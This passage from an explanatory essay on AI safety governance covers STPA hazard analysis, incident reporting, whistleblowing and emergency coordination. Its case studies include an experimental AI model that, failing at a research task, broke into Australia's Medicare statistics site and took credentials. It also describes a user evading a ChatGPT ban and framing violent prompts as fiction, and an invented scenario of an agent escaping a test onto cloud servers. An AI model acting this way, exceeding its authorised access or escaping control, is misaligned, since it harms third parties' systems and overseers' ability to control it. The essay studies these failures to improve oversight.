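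After listing unsafe instructions, analysts use the four conditions to work out why a controller might give them. Waymo's June recall report attributes the spring entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first cause concerns the car's goals, while the second concerns its observation or its model. They need different repairs, because better cameras would not help a car that recognises the cones but ranks them below another danger.

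The June repair addressed both causes. Waymo improved recognition of construction zones and raised their priority. The cars would also slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles when they detected a possible construction zone. But these last two safeguards depend on the detection that had failed. They also may not have applied on 6 November, when the officers were clearing debris rather than protecting roadworks. No public finding attributes that incident to this gap, but STPA is meant to look for such gaps before cars return to the freeway.

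Regulators need causal scenarios too. According to Transport Topics' summary, the DMV's expanded reports cover system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and collisions. A car that drives smoothly through a row of cones might produce none of these. The DMV may have other sources, though, and a widely shared video showed the traffic break.

NHTSA faces a similar difficulty. Waymo's report on the spring incidents is dated 2 July, a week after the cars had begun returning to freeways. NHTSA could more easily check whether the promised update existed than whether it would work. The agency has since opened an inquiry into another Waymo repair, a software update meant to make its cars wait for stopped school buses. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations came after Waymo said the update was in place.

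The last step turns each scenario into a constraint on a named body. The car must treat a coned lane as closed even when it is avoiding something else. It must keep obeying an officer's last instruction until the officer or Waymo's staff release it. Before lifting a restriction, Waymo must test each repair against every recorded entry into a closed lane and against closures that don't involve construction. The road authority must tell companies when a closure moves. The DMV must receive a report of every entry, even if nothing went wrong.

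Dobbe cites three of Leveson's principles for designing systems that people and machines control together. People should have more than one way to intervene, enough time to do so in small steps, and a chance to notice and reverse an error before it does damage. A remote operator who learns of a wrong turn only when the car is among the workers has none of these. Removing the hazard, as the ban does, is better still, though it also removes whatever benefit freeway trips had.

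### Trials on AI systems

Driverless cars are close to the machines for which engineers developed STPA. Three studies have applied its ideas to other kinds of AI.

Delfos and colleagues (2024), in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, interviewed Dutch public sector professionals about the risks of machine learning and compared their answers with what systems theory would predict. The interviewees tended not to mention explicit safety goals and constraints, safety control structures, or the drift towards higher risk. This suggests that the method could add to their work. But the study recorded perceptions, and the interviewees may have had safeguards they didn't mention.

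*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three cases, which used linear regression (a simple statistical method), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and a generative model. The researchers found that the main steps worked with a few adaptations, and wrote a guide for other analysts. The range of techniques makes the result more convincing, but the researchers judged the usefulness of their own analyses.

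*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) covers the most powerful models. Mylius took a published scenario in which a developer tries to keep an AI agent under control even if the agent works against its safeguards, listed unsafe control actions, and traced how some of them could arise. He concluded that STPA can reveal causes that less structured methods may miss, and that language models could do part of the analysis. This was an exercise on paper. A longer list of possible causes is useful only if it includes the ones that matter, and somebody still has to decide which to address first.

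None of these studies measured whether STPA reduced harm. The Waymo example cannot show this either, because anyone who works through it now already knows about the traffic break and the obstructed officer. A fairer test would give two teams of analysts only the records from April and May, ask one to apply STPA and the other to use another method, and compare both sets of predictions with what happened in the autumn. Until somebody runs such tests, the case for STPA in AI rests mainly on its logic and its use in other industries.

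Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes perform risk management as an end in itself, without reducing any risk. This can happen even with a good method. For example, managers might file an STPA report and return the cars to the road without acting on it.

### What if nobody is in charge?

A control structure looks like a chain of command, but the institutions around an AI system seldom form one. The DMV can restrict Waymo, but it does not run the highway patrol or plan roadworks. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, neither company had authority over the other. An analyst can write that a developer must warn every outside organisation its agents might reach, but writing down that duty does not give anyone the power to enforce it.

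Institutions may also disagree about the goal. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is also true on freeways, the ban could increase total injuries by moving passengers into cars with human drivers. The DMV's stated concern was the danger to workers in closed lanes. Both aims are reasonable, and STPA would list both losses, but it offers no way to decide how much extra danger to passengers is acceptable in return for protecting a road crew.

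Defenders of the method can answer part of this objection. Dobbe stresses that control in Leveson's sense includes physical design, regulation and workplace culture as well as direct orders. Several independent bodies can each enforce one constraint without a common superior. The diagram can also show where a superior is missing, which can help people argue for one. California's emergency rules did something like this when they gave local officials a direct channel to driverless car companies that the officials could not have created themselves.

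That answer works well within one state, where a legislature can add the missing link. It works much less well between countries or rival developers. An analyst can still identify the missing link and the institutions that could supply it, but those institutions have to agree, and each may have good commercial or political reasons to refuse. STPA is therefore more useful for working out what an agreement should contain than for reaching one.

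Whoever draws the diagram also gains influence over the people in it. Dobbe cautions that system safety methods "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships". He does not think this is necessarily bad, but he wants analysts to be open about it and to involve vulnerable people in designing the controls. The Dutch tax authority could have drawn a control structure for catching fraud that showed families only as the thing being controlled. Waymo's engineers might likewise show road workers only as something for the car to avoid. The workers would probably add an arrow from the crew to the company, so that a foreman who sees a driverless car among the cones can reach someone able to stop the next one.

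## How does a warning reach the institution that can act on it?

When a foreman sees a driverless car among the traffic cones, a warning helps only if it reaches someone who can stop the next car. Whoever notices a danger has to judge it serious, have permission to report it (or be willing to report it without permission) and know whom to tell. The recipient then has to understand the message and have the power to act.

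### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, the model had trouble finding the figures. It then got into the non-public part of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

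The dates below come mainly from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order. The last date comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the Medicare website (18 June in the United States) |
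| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw in its website |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
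| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

The longest delay, nearly eight weeks, came before OpenAI noticed the breach, which it found only because the Hugging Face break-in in July led it to review earlier training and testing. OpenAI then waited another four weeks before telling Australia. It says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed report, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The report was still inaccurate after the wait. The email of 10 September mentioned no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the list of retrieved items that OpenAI published 18 days later included credentials.

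OpenAI also sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public, although a better one was easy to find. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the national cybersecurity agency, had published a notice about the Hugging Face incident. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and has said that Altman did not mention the breach.

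Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI executive Jason Kwon conceded to Australian lawmakers on 6 October that the company had botched its handling of the hack (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*). But the government took twelve days to reply to an email that offered a briefing and evidence. Services Australia has also been slow to give warnings, taking 50 days or more to report 117 of the 165 data breaches it reported to the privacy regulator over seven years, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

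### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI eventually warned Australia, but before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, it banned the killer's ChatGPT account without warning anyone. Its automated safeguards had flagged the account in June 2025 after conversations about gun violence, and human reviewers had examined it. On 10 February 2026 she killed two people at home, then five children and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself.

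The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about why the company did not contact police. British Columbia sued in September, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to call the police. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The husband of the educational assistant alleges that OpenAI's investigations team twice recommended a referral, and that concern for the company's reputation and valuation influenced the refusals. OpenAI replies that its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting police. It denies that Altman took part in the decision or that commercial concerns affected it. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*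 gives both accounts. No court has yet ruled on them.

She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. The husband's complaint alleges that ChatGPT advised her to present violent prompts as fiction and discussed firearms and mass-casualty planning with her. OpenAI counters that the model refused more than 1,800 of her prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI's point about the model's behavior is fair, but so many refusals were also information about the user. OpenAI connected the second account to her only after her name became public.

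Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. OpenAI has also loosened its criteria for referrals, and said it would set up direct contact with Canadian authorities and get better at detecting banned users who return. In early December 2026, it asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn. This is consistent with the apology, since a company can deserve blame without being legally liable. A hearing is due on 11 February 2027. OpenAI has made a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

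The warning therefore failed when OpenAI judged how serious the danger was. Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented an attack that came eight months later, but unlike OpenAI, they could have combined the report with whatever else they knew about her.

### Should AI companies have to warn the police?

The best-known duty to warn comes from a murder in California. In 1969 a psychologist told campus police that a patient intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The police briefly detained the patient and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. OpenAI argues that it has no such duty, and that the duty belongs to a psychotherapist whose patient makes "a serious threat against a readily identifiable person" (quoted in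 Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). A therapist has met the patient and is trained to judge threats, whereas a chatbot company usually has only text, which may be fiction.

Privacy is another reason for caution. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts they would never act on, sometimes because they want help, and they may stop if they expect a visit from the police. Such a visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. A broad duty to report would also push companies to monitor everyone's conversations more closely.

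False alarms are the most serious practical problem, because very few users plan attacks. Suppose that a chatbot has a billion users and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector that finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other users would still flag about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one report in a thousand would be about a real attacker. US police already have a similar problem. Online companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, which received about 20.5 million reports in 2024. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman et al., 2024) found that police struggled to tell which of such reports were urgent.

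This is a good argument against reporting every automated flag, but a much weaker one against a duty to report that begins after human review. If reviewers in the example kept all 90 real cases and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about one report in twelve would be correct. Police could investigate those reports. Human reviewers had already examined the Tumbler Ridge account, and OpenAI considered it dangerous enough to ban.

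A narrow duty could require a company to contact police when trained reviewers find a serious threat of violence, even if they cannot show that an attack is imminent. It would also need to say which police force to contact and how much of the conversation to send. US law on stored communications already lets companies disclose messages in an emergency that threatens life, but does not make them do so. (In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that this law covers ChatGPT at all.)

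### What developers must report

Newer laws, including New York's from January 2027, require AI companies to report some incidents to regulators.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority where it happened | No public register of incidents |
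| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, which under the code of practice include serious security breaches involving the model | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No public register of incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for imminent danger | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
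| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by the office |

The EU's reporting rule for high-risk AI systems will have little effect until December 2027, when the postponed duties for those systems begin. Even then, it will mostly not cover medical devices, which have their own reporting system. For those devices, the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

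None of these rules clearly covers either of OpenAI's cases. The Medicare breach did not meet California's triggers because it injured nobody and the model got past an Australian website's defences, not its own developer's monitoring. The breach also happened outside the EU and involved a model that was not on the market. The Tumbler Ridge shooting probably had too few victims to count as a catastrophic risk under California's law, and the danger came from a user, not from a model out of control. The rules are also meant for reporting failures to AI regulators rather than reporting people to the police.

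California's clause on deceptive models is unusual because it can apply before anyone is hurt. Most other triggers in the table require actual harm, so they exclude nearly all near misses. New York's original bill went further and would have covered a model acting on its own initiative, or a critical failure of its controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Medicare breach might have qualified under this definition, which later amendments narrowed.

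A deadline also helps only after somebody has noticed the incident. If California's rule had covered the Medicare breach, Australia might have learned of it roughly two weeks earlier, provided the rule required notice to the victim as well as to the state. OpenAI would still have taken eight weeks to find the breach. Shortening that delay would require a duty to keep and review records of what agents do on other people's systems.

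### Voluntary reports and public databases

Some companies publish more than the law requires. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Other developers can check their own agents for the same behaviour, and they would have learned much less from a confidential report to a California regulator.

The number 19 is hard to interpret, however, because OpenAI decided which records to search, what counted as misbehaviour and when to publish. A developer that searches carefully and publishes what it finds can look more dangerous than one that never searches. Competitors can also learn from its findings without publishing their own, while the company that reports faces the embarrassment.

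Public databases collect cases from many companies. The AI Incident Database, which went online in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group press reports about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Both help people find examples and notice new kinds of harm, but neither can show how common a harm is. A rise in entries may reflect more accidents, more AI use or more interest from journalists. Events in countries with little press coverage, or in languages the editors don't read, are more likely to be missing.

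These databases also record few near misses, because journalists seldom hear of them. No news story about the Medicare breach appeared from June until September 2026, so the databases had no report to index. Press reports rarely identify the model's version, its instructions or the other suppliers involved, and another hospital or developer would need those details to find the same fault. ECRI can ask for them because healthcare providers report to it directly.

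### Why people keep quiet

A nurse who reports that an AI scribe wrote down the wrong drug may have to admit signing the note without reading it. An engineer who reports a weak safeguard may delay a colleague's product. Many people also stop reporting because nothing happened the last time they reported something. Companies worry about lawsuits, in which an honest internal report can become the plaintiff's best evidence.

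The safety researcher Sidney Dekker addresses the fear of punishment in *Just Culture* (2007). In a just culture, people can report mistakes without expecting punishment for honest errors, but they still answer for unacceptable conduct. Dekker mainly argues that no clear line separates the two. Somebody has to draw it, usually after learning the outcome, and the same slip looks much worse if a patient died. He therefore focuses less on where the line lies than on how an organisation draws it, and he asks organisations to settle parts of that process in advance.

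An organization that wants staff to report safety problems first has to decide who will judge whether someone's conduct was acceptable. Staff are unlikely to trust a manager whose own choices contributed to the accident. The organization then has to decide what part people who know the work will play, since another nurse may be the only person who knows that everyone on the ward signs notes unread at the end of a shift. Last, it has to decide how far to protect safety reports from courts and prosecutors. An employer's promise of confidentiality is worth little if a court can demand the reports.

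Legal protection can conflict with the interests of those who were harmed. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 3 December a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations wholly sealed in court and allowed only narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons. A sensible compromise is to protect what a person volunteers in a safety report but leave the underlying records open to the courts. An OpenAI reviewer could then admit to misjudging an account without the admission becoming evidence, and the families could still obtain the chats.

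### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation has had a reporting system on similar principles for half a century. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

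The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has aviation expertise but no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and the FAA continued to pay for the system.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Expert analysts read it and may telephone the reporter with questions. They then remove identifying details and return the part of the form with the reporter's name to the reporter. NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA or others who can correct them, and puts many of the anonymised reports in a public database.

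The FAA also gives people a reason to report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspension, even if it learns of the violation in another way. It can still record the violation. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years.

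NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1976, and around 100,000 in a typical recent year. NASA warns that the totals cannot show how often an error occurs, because people choose whether to report. Nobody verifies most of the accounts, and analysts do not study every report in full. NASA can alert the FAA to a confusing approach chart but cannot order anyone to change it.

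An AI version of aviation's confidential reporting system would probably suit doctors, teachers and other users well, because there are enough of them that a report would be hard to trace to one person. It would suit developers less well, because only a few companies train the most powerful models, and a report about an agent escaping from a test could reveal its source even without names. The FAA can also offer pilots protection because it controls the penalties they fear most, whereas no single AI regulator could promise a developer protection from the Australian government, a California court and its own customers. A developer's engineers could still report to a neutral body in confidence, but their employer might object.

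### When a report leaves the company without permission

Whistleblower laws protect people who report a danger against their employer's wishes. AI companies have sometimes made such reporting difficult. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them did not yet involve breaking the law.

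California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the company's response. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, not engineers on other teams or contractors, and it does not protect disclosures to the press.

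The EU's general whistleblower law has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors as well as employees, and protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. Unlike California's law, it protects people only if they report a suspected breach of the rules.

Even if SB 53 had been in force in June 2025, it would have done little to protect an OpenAI reviewer who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge account to the Canadian police. One user's threat would not normally count as a catastrophic risk, and the law does not list the Canadian police among its recipients. To protect such a reviewer, a law would have to cover good-faith reports of a serious threat to life, regardless of the number of likely victims, when made to the police force that could act.

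## How can institutions prepare to act together in an emergency?

Even when a warning arrives in time, a developer, a hospital and the police may have to work out on the spot who should do what. Mengesha thinks AI companies have hardly planned for this. Under their safety policies, the largest developers test models for dangerous capabilities and withhold models that lack the required safeguards. The policies also specify who decides and which test results require action. These measures all concern prevention within a single company. The developer's cloud provider and the hospitals that use its models don't know what it would do if a safeguard failed, and it doesn't know what they would do. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap.

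One example in the paper is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself, and nobody is sure how dangerous it is. The organisations involved would then be having their most important conversations for the first time. Mengesha still considers prevention the better investment against the worst risks, but prevention that works 99% of the time still sometimes fails. Institutions may also find it easier to agree on planning a response. Even if they disagree about how likely a disaster is, or about where the danger begins (the uncertainty that ended cooperation in the threshold experiments), they can tell one another what they would do if it happened.

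Fields with longer experience of disasters make three kinds of arrangement in advance. The first is a commitment to notify. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain outbreaks to the World Health Organization within a fixed time, even if they are still unsure how serious they are. The second is compatible procedures, such as the International Nuclear Event Scale, which grades accidents from 1 to 7 so that officials in different countries don't have to argue over what "serious" means. The third is a standing forum. In the United States, a lead federal agency for each critical sector, such as energy or healthcare, regularly brings together the companies that run that sector.

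Copying these arrangements will be difficult. A nuclear accident is easy to recognise, but an AI incident might begin as a cyberattack and end as a failure of safety procedures in a biology laboratory. The older fields also built trust over decades, often after accidents, and Mengesha doubts that the AI field will have that long.

### The Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel of technical experts, with rotating membership, would choose the scenarios and specify the harm each could cause. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file "if-then" plans. Each plan would state the trigger for action, the organisation's response and the resources it would commit. All filings would have the same format and a time stamp, so that they would be easy to compare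 and hard to rewrite afterwards.

The authority would compare the plans to find necessary actions that nobody has promised and work that two organisations both intend to do. It would suggest changes, and the participants would practise in drills. The panel would revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

Organisations whose plans score well could receive lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing power, or the right to bid for government contracts. They might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. Organisations with poor scores would face more audits and have to hold more capital.

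### A worked filing

Suppose the panel writes a scenario in which an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and runs copies of itself on a cloud provider's servers. The copies have entered several customers' accounts, including one that holds a hospital network's medication records. The four plans below are invented.

| Institution | If | Then | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its monitoring finds the agent outside the test | Give the cloud provider a list of affected accounts within 1 hour; tell the government agency within 24 hours | Two engineers on call |
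| Cloud provider | A developer reports an escaped agent | Freeze every affected account within 2 hours | A security team on duty day and night |
| Hospital network | Somebody warns it that medication records will become unavailable | Print every patient's medication list, which takes 4 hours, then work on paper | Printers and extra pharmacists |
| Government agency | Two organisations report the same incident | Hold a call with everyone affected within 4 hours | A duty officer |

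Each plan is sensible alone, but together they could leave nurses without medication lists. The cloud provider may freeze the records up to three hours after the developer finds the agent. Nobody has promised to warn the hospitals, and even an immediate warning would come an hour too late for them to finish printing. The agency would never hold its call, because it waits for two reports and only the developer plans to send one.

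Some of this is easy to fix. The developer can tell the agency and the cloud provider at the same time, and the agency can act on a single report and warn the hospitals. Delaying the freeze is riskier, since the agent could alter a dose while it still has access to the records. The hospitals could instead print the lists every night and add only the day's changes in an emergency. They are unlikely to think of this by themselves, because they don't know about the freeze, and the cloud provider doesn't know about the printing.

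### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody then knew how to exploit it. The security team worked by consensus and could not choose between several imperfect fixes, so work on the flaw repeatedly stalled.

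That changed when the security firm Calif audited PHP as part of an OpenAI programme and showed that an attack was possible. The table combines dates from the Foundation, EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) and the account of Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software supplier Chainguard, in Barnes's *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026).

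| Date (times in UTC) | Who told whom |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the flaw to PHP's maintainers |
| 24 August | The security firm Wiz reports further ways to exploit it |
| 16 October | One of the original researchers tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers begin to circulate online |
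| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes repaired software |
| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP's maintainers release the repairs to everyone |

The planned order was sound. The people who could repair PHP were to hear first, then the companies that package it for others, then the public. Nils Adermann, a board member of the Foundation, said close to 100 vendors were observing the embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set time.

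The PHP news embargo held until the last two days. A forum user who leaked the news later claimed not to have known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*), and the maintainers brought the release forward by a day. Chainguard then published the repair about six hours before everyone else, which let attackers study it while most websites were still unprotected.

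Lorenc says that other vendors had confirmed attacks and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. Adermann replies that the vendors had reported only failed attempts, and that Chainguard acted without contacting the PHP team. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the earliest attempts to 17 October, which is compatible with both accounts. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that somebody is always probing popular software, so an embargo that ended at the first attempt would never last. This argument is persuasive, but the vendors evidently had no shared understanding of what counted as an attack or who would decide that one had happened. An if-then plan that left those questions open would fail in the same way.

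Website operators were the last to learn of the flaws. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many spent the day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the patch. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline. PHP's maintainers no longer patch versions older than 8.2, and Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable systems might never be patched.

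An earlier public notice, without details, would have given operators time to check their systems, but it could also have helped attackers. Lorenc says Chainguard found the flaw on the night of 16 October, before it had the full details, by giving an AI model a basic prompt to look for serious vulnerabilities in PHP. A hint may now be enough for anyone with a capable model to find such a flaw.

Despite the quarrel, the response largely worked. Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the feared wave of website hacks had mostly not happened by 30 October. But one of the October fixes was incomplete, and the maintainers issued another in November, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

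### The cryptography notice

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Before the statement, they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot work out how long the government knew before the public did.

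The public first heard about the encryption flaws on 2 December, from two official notices. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat". Both can be true, since a serious threat need not be immediate, but readers had to work that out for themselves. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets, and that the companies and the government coordinated statements to calm them. The agencies could have agreed on one wording before 2 December with very little effort.

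There were good reasons to tell a government early. Nobody can repair a weakness in mathematics the way PHP's maintainers can repair PHP, so every organisation that relies on the affected cryptography has to replace it. A government can order its own agencies to do so and urge everyone else to follow. Secrecy also does less damage here than it would have done with PHP, because the replacement, a set of "post-quantum" standards, already exists and rests on different mathematics. Organisations can adopt it without learning what the weakness is or revealing it to attackers. Both companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

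The secrecy still has drawbacks. A bank with thousands of systems cannot tell which to replace first, and bitcoin owners cannot tell whether the mathematics behind its signatures is affected. The Record reported that the US had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, but other governments may have learned of the problem from the public notices. They also have particular reason to be distrustful, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. No public evidence suggests that it has exploited these weaknesses, but until people abroad have replaced the affected systems, they have to trust that it hasn't.

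The notice was also a hint, like the one Chainguard received, because laboratories elsewhere now know there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that laboratories outside America are also doing research, which is a reason both to hurry the switch and to say little about the weaknesses.

### Would the registry work?

False alarms would be a constant problem. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. If every report had set off an emergency plan, people would soon have stopped responding. Mengesha accepts that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the triggers. The proposed bond could make this worse, because an organisation that fears losing its money may act on weak evidence, or may choose a trigger so strict that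 it is almost never met. A better approach would be to match the action to the strength of the evidence. In the hospital scenario, a first sign of trouble could start the printing, which is cheap, and only a confirmed escape would justify the freeze.

Secrecy is harder to arrange. An attacker who learns from a plan how quickly a cloud provider will freeze accounts also knows how long they have to act. Mengesha suggests sharing the scenarios widely but restricting the plans to the organisations involved and the authority. The PHP embargo suggests that a large group can keep such a secret for a while but not indefinitely. Restricting the plans also prevents patients' groups and journalists from checking them. The authority could at least publish which organisations have passed a drill.

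Some organisations would file empty plans. Mengesha warns that organisations may promise actions they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that filing a plan can give everyone false confidence. Rewarding the quality of the plan would favour organisations that write well. Discussion exercises would catch some bad plans, but only an unannounced drill would reveal that an engineer fails to answer the phone at three in the morning.

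Nobody has yet tried the registry. Mengesha argues that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later, and that even partial participation reduces uncertainty about what others will do. This is plausible as long as participants don't mistake the plans for readiness. Mengesha notes that countries' capacity to carry out the International Health Regulations, for instance, has lagged behind their formal commitments. A small trial could involve a few scenarios, some willing organisations, a reviewer and regular exercises. The hospital scenario suggests starting by comparing plans, which needs no bonds or rewards and exposes the most dangerous gaps.

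### Does wider coordination need a crisis?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing become too serious. One precedent is the emergency hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

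Chatham House recommends that governments draft agreements now and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement, for later. It argues that crises seldom create new arrangements and more often bring existing ones into use. Its example is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol limiting certain refrigerant gases, which the US had fully drafted years before countries agreed to it in Kigali in 2016. No sudden emergency produced that agreement, so the example supports having a draft ready more than it supports the claim about crises. Chatham House also recommends direct communication lines between officials, and rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models). It would let emergency powers take effect automatically under defined conditions, subject to court review. That would make false alarms more serious, because a mistaken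 trigger could restrict a whole industry.

If institutions wait for a crisis to make them cooperate, people will be hurt first, perhaps on a scale that leaves little chance to learn from it. A crisis also does not guarantee agreement. Chatham House points out that disputes over the origin of COVID-19 deepened political divisions, and governments could similarly blame one another for an AI disaster whose cause is unclear.

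Warnings less serious than a demonstrated attack may not be enough to force a decision. PHP's maintainers had known of a possible problem since 2024, but they made fixing it their top priority only after Calif demonstrated an attack in August 2026. If a criminal had worked out the attack first, the maintainers would not have had ten weeks to prepare.

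## Who coordinates the institutions?

Somebody would have to keep Mengesha's registry, run the drills, and bring governments together to draft the agreements that Chatham House wants ready before a crisis. No single organisation does all of this for AI, but several do parts of it. They differ in who runs them and in what they can require others to do.

### Three ways to run a network

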